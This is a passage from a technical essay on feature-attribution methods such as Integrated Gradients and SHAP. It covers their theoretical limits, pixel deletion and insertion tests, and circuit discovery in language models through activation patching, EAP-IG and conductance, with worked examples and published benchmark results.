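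By this standard, the gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the user knows an upper limit on its size, because the slope can change in a tiny region around the input without affecting the scores of the sampled points. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when the depth is limited. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

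Their argument about gradients extends to IG. With two or more dimensions, the line from baseline to input has zero volume, so a random sample almost never contains a point on it. We can keep the model unchanged in a thin tube around the line, which preserves every attribution, and choose any scores for the sampled points outside the tube.

Plain gradients are not always a good guide to the effect of small changes. Günther and colleagues show that gradients lose all their information on linear functions with tiny wiggles added. For example, 3x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from 3x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −7 and 13. Raising x by 0.1 always raises the function's value by about 0.3, but an estimate based on the gradient at a single point can be completely wrong. IG from 0 to 1 averages out the wiggles and gives very nearly 3.

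In more dimensions, though, a wiggle can run alongside the line and escape the averaging. Take

F = 3x₁ + x₂ + 0.001·sin(10,000(x₂ − x₁))

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two coordinates are equal everywhere on the line, so the partial derivatives stay at −7 and 11, and those are the attributions. They add up to 4, as completeness requires. But x₁ has a removal effect of about 3 and x₂ of about 1, so a wiggle of a thousandth has reversed the order. Moving the baseline to (0, 0.01) gives about 3.05 and 0.94, which is another reason to compare rankings across nearby baselines.

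A limit on curvature rules out such cases. By the bound from the comparison with Taylor methods, IGᵤ differs from the slope at the input times the displacement dᵤ by at most M × D × |dᵤ| / 2, where M is the greatest curvature on the line and D is the line's length. If |IGᵤ| exceeds this bound, IGᵤ / dᵤ has the same sign as the slope. The bound is tight in one dimension. For example, with baseline 0 and input 1, the function 2x − x² has a curvature of 2 in absolute value and an attribution of 1, which equals the bound, and its slope at the input is zero.

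For a ranking, suppose that

IGᵤ − IGᵥ > M × D × (|dᵤ| + |dᵥ|) / 2

Then u also ranks above v by slope times displacement at the input. This is the order that matters if each dimension moves further from its baseline by the same small fraction of its displacement. With attributions of 3 and 1 and both displacements equal to 1, the condition holds if M is below about 1.41. Few deep networks have a guaranteed curvature limit like this, and a network with kinks has no finite limit.

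Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with information about how complex the model is. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data, but consider them a problem in high-risk uses, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions. Their standard is demanding, because knowing the exact score at one point doesn't make an explanation informative if a random sample almost never includes that point. An engineer who asks what the score would be with the fan speed back at its normal value is asking about such a point. The standard therefore suits users who want to generalise from an explanation better than those who want to make one specific comparison.

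### Querying the model directly

Someone with access to the model can change the input and see how the score changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this once the user has defined the task concretely, and argue that evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

Ranking a detector's 12 readings by the effect of particular small changes takes 25 evaluations: one at the input and two for each reading, with that reading slightly raised and slightly lowered. The engineer has to choose the size of the changes, which is part of defining the question. Using attributions hides this choice without removing it.

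A guarantee about every point near the input takes more evaluations. For ten features, the approach in Bilodeau and colleagues needs about 20,000. One reason is that samples can miss small regions. If the score drops in only 1% of the neighbourhood, 300 random points will miss that part about 5% of the time. Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two features change together.

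The loan applicant usually can't query the model at will and has to rely on the lender's explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied whether users or an outside auditor could check explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive and testing them for consistency. They proved that this can take an impractically large number of queries, particularly when the input has many dimensions. Applicants may then be unable to verify that the lender hasn't made the explanations up.

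## Tests of attribution rankings against removing inputs and components

IG did little better than guessing at predicting the effect of small changes, but that is a harsh test. A fairer test is to return the top-ranked dimensions to their baseline values and measure how far the score falls.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) distinguish between checking whether more important pixels rank higher (ordering) and checking whether equal shares of the attribution produce equal changes in the output (proportionality).

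Each check has a necessity version and a sufficiency version. For ordering, the necessity test is deletion, which starts with the full image and sets pixels to the baseline value, highest attribution first. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a lower average score during deletion is better. The sufficiency test is insertion, which starts with the baseline image and adds the input's pixels in the same order, so a higher average score is better. Both tests use only the pixels with positive attributions.

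Wang and colleagues show why deletion alone isn't enough with the model max(x₁, x₂), which ignores a third input, x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The deletion test rates the ranking x₃, x₂, x₁ and the ranking x₁, x₃, x₂ equally, because under both the score stays at 1 until the last deletion, even though the first ranking puts the ignored input at the top. Insertion separates them, because inserting x₁ first raises the score to 1, while inserting x₃ first leaves it at 0.

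The worked example F = x₁²·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ gives a more awkward result. The averages below include the starting and final scores.

| Order | Average score during deletion (lower is better) | Average score during insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ (IG) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (gradient at the input) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (solo effect, with the tie broken) | 0.625 | 0.625 |

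IG's order gives the best possible result on deletion but the worst possible result on insertion. Deleting x₁ destroys the product, so deleting x₃ next does the most damage. On insertion, x₁ has no effect without x₂, so inserting x₃ between them delays the product.

Ranking inputs by removal effect puts x₁ and x₂ ahead of x₃. This order does worse than IG's in the deletion test because the removal effect measures the deletion of each input on its own, while the deletion test removes inputs cumulatively.

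### Equal shares of attribution

An attribution method can rank inputs correctly but misstate the size of their influence. Wang and colleagues use the model 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1). With a zero baseline, IG assigns 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. A method that assigned 10 and 1 would produce the same ranking, and therefore the same deletion and insertion results, but would greatly overstate the influence of x₁.

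The proportionality test for necessity catches such errors. It deletes pixels from the top of the ranking until they account for a given share of the total positive attribution. Then it starts again from the full image and deletes pixels from the bottom until they account for the same share. The model's scores after the two deletions should match. The measure averages the gap between them over all shares from 0 to 1, and adds a penalty if deleting every pixel with positive attribution doesn't bring the score down to the baseline score. The sufficiency version inserts pixels instead.

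Suppose a method gives 2, 1 and 1 to the inputs of 4x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1). It ranks the inputs correctly, but its attributions aren't proportional to the effects of deleting them. Although x₁ gets as much attribution as x₂ and x₃ together, deleting x₁ lowers the score by 4, while deleting both x₂ and x₃ lowers it by only 2.

In this terminology, Sipple and Youssef's property is a kind of ordering, since it places no requirement on shares. Wang and colleagues' proportionality is closer to the everyday meaning, and it measures influence by deleting pixels. Its strictest form, which they give as the motivation for their test, requires the effects of deleting any two sets of pixels to be in the same ratio as the sets' attributions. No method can achieve this for x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). Deleting x₁ lowers the score by 1, and so does deleting both inputs, so x₁ would need the same attribution as the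 pair, leaving x₂ with none. The same argument leaves x₁ with none. The test itself is more lenient because it compares only sets with equal shares, and an even split passes here.

Wang and colleagues ran the tests on 9,600 ImageNet images with VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. They used a black baseline and 50 steps for IG. IG ordered necessary pixels better than gradient times input, but its proportionality was not significantly better. They suggest this is because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, did relatively well on necessity ordering. Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions, did relatively well on sufficiency ordering. No method was clearly best on everything, and the published results are box plots that overlap a lot, so I wouldn't read much into the smaller differences.

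### When deletion creates a strange input

A photograph with a few thousand scattered pixels blacked out may be unlike any image in the classifier's training data. If the score falls, it may be because the removed pixels mattered or because the classifier responds unpredictably to speckled images.

For a small example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the training data and that the network learned

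F = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 3(x₁ − x₂)²

The second term is zero on all the training data, so training did not discourage it. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), IG gives 1/2 to each dimension. Deleting x₁ lowers the score from 1 to −2.5, a fall of 3.5, which is seven times its attribution. Whether this counts against IG depends on the use. If the two inputs are duplicate sensors and one can fail, then (0, 1) is a realistic input and the engineer needs to know about the fall. If they are neighbouring pixels, we can probably learn little from the fall about how the classifier handles photographs.

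Deletion tests also require the analyst to choose a replacement value. If the analyst computes IG with a black baseline and then deletes pixels by blacking them out, a pixel that is already black gets zero attribution, and deleting it changes nothing. The test therefore can't reveal that black was a bad choice.

### Patching a language model

Researchers who study the internals of language models face the same problem and have a partial solution. A language model consists of components, mainly attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) and MLPs (small networks that process each position separately). An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Researchers often try to find a circuit, a small set of edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task.

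*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats an earlier warning that setting components to zero can break a model even when the components are unimportant. Activation patching uses a second prompt instead. For example, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces one edge's activity with its activity on the corrupted prompt, and measures how much the preference for "are" falls. This fall is the effect of removing the edge, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.

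*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that patching sets components only to values they would take for some input. This is an improvement on setting them to zero, although a normal run may still never combine one corrupted value with many clean ones.

Patching every edge separately is expensive. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, and each needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together by multiplying a gradient by a displacement. It therefore has the saturation problem that led to IG. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

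1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and record each component's output on both.
2. Convert both prompts into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and create m blends on the straight line between them. (There is no halfway point between "key" and "keys" as text, but there is one between their embeddings.)
3. Run the model on each blend, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of every component. The loss is the negative of the measured preference.
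4. For each edge, average the receiving component's gradients over the blends, and multiply the average by the change in the sending component's output between the two prompts.
5. Build the circuit backwards from the model's output. At each step, add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far.

With m = 1, the only blend is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.

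A circuit is tested by patching every edge outside it with activations from a corrupted prompt. Its faithfulness is 1 if the patched model's preference matches the full model's preference on the original prompt, and 0 if it matches the full model's preference on the corrupted prompt.

### Better at the top, worse overall

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and direct patching on six simple tasks with GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six. On the task of naming a capital's country, their faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. But on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives an object, the faithfulness of circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while that of circuits from direct patching soon passed 0.8.

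They also found that, on every task, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the effects measured by patching, and EAP's correlation was lower. But EAP's rankings agreed with patching significantly better than EAP-IG's did by Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order.

This is because GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and in most of them neither edge matters much. Pearson's correlation depends much more on the few large effects. Averaging gradients along a line made the complete ranking worse but improved the top of it. When Hanna and colleagues looked only at the top of the rankings, EAP-IG overlapped more with patching, but generally only for the top 50 edges or fewer.

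It isn't clear that integrating along the line matters much here. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, and EAP-IG beat this simpler method on only one of the six tasks.

### Benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark covers more models, though all are small by current standards. It measures faithfulness for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and reports the area between the resulting curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower scores are better. They could run direct patching on only three of the benchmark's model-task pairs because it takes so much compute.

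| Model and task | Random ranking | Direct patching | EAP | EAP-IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, who receives the object | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, who receives the object | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On Qwen, the ranking by exact effects did far worse than the rankings by estimated effects. Mueller and colleagues say this may be partly because they ran direct patching on fewer examples. The more basic reason they give is that direct patching measures the effect of removing each edge by itself, while the benchmark removes many edges together. If either of two edges is enough to produce the output, as with the inputs to max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), removing just one has no effect, so both rank at the bottom and the circuit loses both.

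Patching is therefore a questionable standard for judging rankings. By definition, it measures what happens when one edge changes, but a method that disagrees with it can still be better at finding a set of edges that works by itself.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average. Its lead over EAP is less solid than that sounds. Across the 11 combinations of model and task, EAP-IG has the lower area in four, EAP has the lower area in three, and the other four are ties. The averages are 0.068 and 0.075, and the whole of EAP-IG's lead comes from one combination, Qwen on the task of who receives the object. (These figures use the version of EAP-IG described above. A slower version interpolates internal activity instead of embeddings, with mixed results.)

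### Correcting the gradient directly

Other methods may estimate the effect of patching a single component with less compute than IG. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to the gradient estimate to account for curvature.

The worked example shows how the correction helps. At (1, 1, 1), the gradient predicts that returning x₁ to 0 will lower the score by 2, but the score actually falls by 1. The second derivative with respect to x₁ is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, and the corrected estimate is 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the actual fall. IG gives x₁ a value of 2/3, but it moves x₂ and x₃ along with x₁, so this value doesn't estimate the effect of changing x₁ alone. If only x₁ moves, IG gives 1, but this requires a separate integral for every component, which Zhang and Wang estimate takes about 25 GPU-days per task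 for models with at least 8 billion parameters.

The correction needs one additional backward pass. When the displacement is large, dividing it into steps and correcting each one reduces the error bound in proportion to the square of the number of steps. With five steps, this cut the error by 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, the best result at that scale. In the hardest setting tested with smaller models, it was more accurate than IG and used less than a third of the computation.

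A high ratio of the correction to the original estimate is also a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for the other two dimensions, so only x₁ needs correcting. Earlier fixes used the curvature of the component being patched. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the component's. Corrections based on the component's curvature produced errors above 750%.

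EAP and EAP-IG still depend on a baseline. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that both need a matched corrupted prompt. Such a prompt is easy to write when it only requires swapping "keys" and "key", but much harder to write for an open-ended request.

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) use IG rankings to compare designs of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. They rank the connections between features in different layers by IG, cut all but the top ones, and measure how much the model's predictions change. By this measure, a design that reuses features from earlier layers had 38.7% sparser connections than the standard design on GPT-2 small, relative to the number of possible connections. The comparison assumes that IG ranks connections about equally well for both designs.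 If it ranked them badly for one, that design would appear to need more connections than it does.

### Conductance and additive order preservation

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) try to fix another problem with EAP-IG. As the embeddings move at a steady pace along the line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the activity inside the model changes unevenly. It may barely change for most of the way and then jump. EAP-IG averages the gradient over the whole line and multiplies it by the total change in activity, as if the activity had changed steadily.

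Their method, CEAP, scores edges by conductance instead, a measure taken from earlier work on individual neurons. If a₀, a₁, …, a_K are the values of an internal activity at evenly spaced points along the line, and gₖ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activity at point k, then

conductance = Σ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

with k running from 0 to K − 1. Each gradient now counts according to how far the activity moves while that gradient applies. The calculation costs about the same as EAP-IG.

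Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. Suppose that the output is a sum of branches,

F = f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂) + …

where each y is some internal activity that depends on the input. Patching a branch means freezing its y at the starting value while the others move. A scoring method preserves additive order if one branch gets a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching it changes the output more. Conductance does so because, in a sum, the gradient for y₁ is just the slope of f₁. Adding up slope times movement gives the total change in f₁, which is exactly the effect of patching that branch.

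IG lacks this property when it scores internal activity. In Wu and colleagues' counterexample, the input x moves from 0 to 3, and the first branch behaves as follows.

| Part of the path | Change in y₁ | Slope of the output in y₁ | Change in the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| x from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x from 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The branch contributes 2/3 to the output, and its conductance is 2/3. IG multiplies the total change in y₁, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets 10/9. The second branch rises steadily and contributes 1, and both methods give it 1. So IG ranks the first branch higher, although patching the second has the larger effect. (Wu and colleagues print 10/3 and 3 for IG's two scores. They lost a factor of 1/3 when changing the variable of integration, but the order is the same.)

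The counterexample isn't a problem for IG on inputs, because inputs change at a constant rate along the line, so their conductance equals their IG attribution.

This theorem gives a reason to prefer one score to another, because influence here is the effect of patching, which can be measured without using conductance, and a reasonable method does fail. Ordering proportionality instead defines influence as whatever IG computes, so IG can't fail.

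This reason is limited because the theorem covers only sums, where the branches don't interact. Wu and colleagues argue that sums are relevant because the main channel through a language model adds up the outputs of its components, and because any function is approximately a sum to first order. But later layers apply nonlinear functions to that total, and patching is often too large a change for a first-order approximation. Once branches interact, the rankings by conductance and by patching can differ. In the earlier example (0.9x₁² + x₂)², conductance equals IG and ranks x₁ first, while patching gives the removal effect and ranks x₂ first.

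Like ordering proportionality, the property also constrains only the order. Wu and colleagues note that squared conductance has it too.

### How stable are the rankings?

Wu and colleagues' main experiment tested whether CEAP finds the same circuit from different samples of a dataset. For each of three tasks, they took a dataset of about 10,000 prompts, drew four samples of 1,000, and found a circuit from each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. On four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more.

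A method that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would score perfectly on this test, so they also checked faithfulness. CEAP's circuits were faithful, but not consistently more so than EAP-IG's. The theoretical advantage for sums made the rankings steadier but not clearly better. Wu and colleagues suggest that patching everything outside the circuit changes how activity moves inside it, so the scores no longer describe the path the model takes.

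Rewording the prompts had a much larger effect than resampling them. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. On one prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the incorrect form. The circuit found for that prompt gave a difference of 0.072, while a circuit found for a differently worded prompt gave −0.224, making the incorrect form more likely. A ranking averaged over many wordings may therefore combine several mechanisms, much as averaging over baselines combines a ventilation unit's heating and cooling modes.

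Faithfulness can also be misleading because it is a ratio. For one prompt, it was within 0.27 of the ideal value with a 31-edge circuit but off by about 80 with a larger circuit. Such extreme values usually occur when the clean and corrupted prompts produce nearly the same output, which makes the denominator tiny. Suppose the full model's output changes by 1 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another, and the circuit misses each change by 0.1. The errors are 10% and 1,000%, which average 505%. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the total miss by the total change instead, which gives about 20% in this example.

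### Do Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree?

SHAP is the most common alternative to IG, and agreement between the two would be some reassurance that a ranking doesn't depend on the method, but the evidence for agreement is limited. Gravanis and colleagues found both agreement and disagreement on the simulated chemical plant. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks* reports rank correlations of about 0.7, but these compare each method with a common reference ranking. Two rankings that each have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with a third can be almost uncorrelated with each other.

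Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, applied both methods to three hate speech classifiers. They measured how well the attributions picked out the words that human annotators highlighted, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | ADV-RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
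| SHAP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The classifiers ranked in the same order under IG and SHAP. For BERT, IG explanations matched the annotators best on posts about women and worst on posts about refugees, whereas SHAP explanations matched them best on posts about Arabs and worst on posts about Jews. For the other two classifiers, the best and worst groups were the same under both methods.

This agreement is about classifiers, and it doesn't show that IG and SHAP rank the words of a post alike. Suppose a post has four words, A, B, C and D, and annotators highlighted only A and B. The rankings A, C, B, D and B, D, A, C match the annotations equally well, because both put highlighted words first and third. But they differ on which word matters most.
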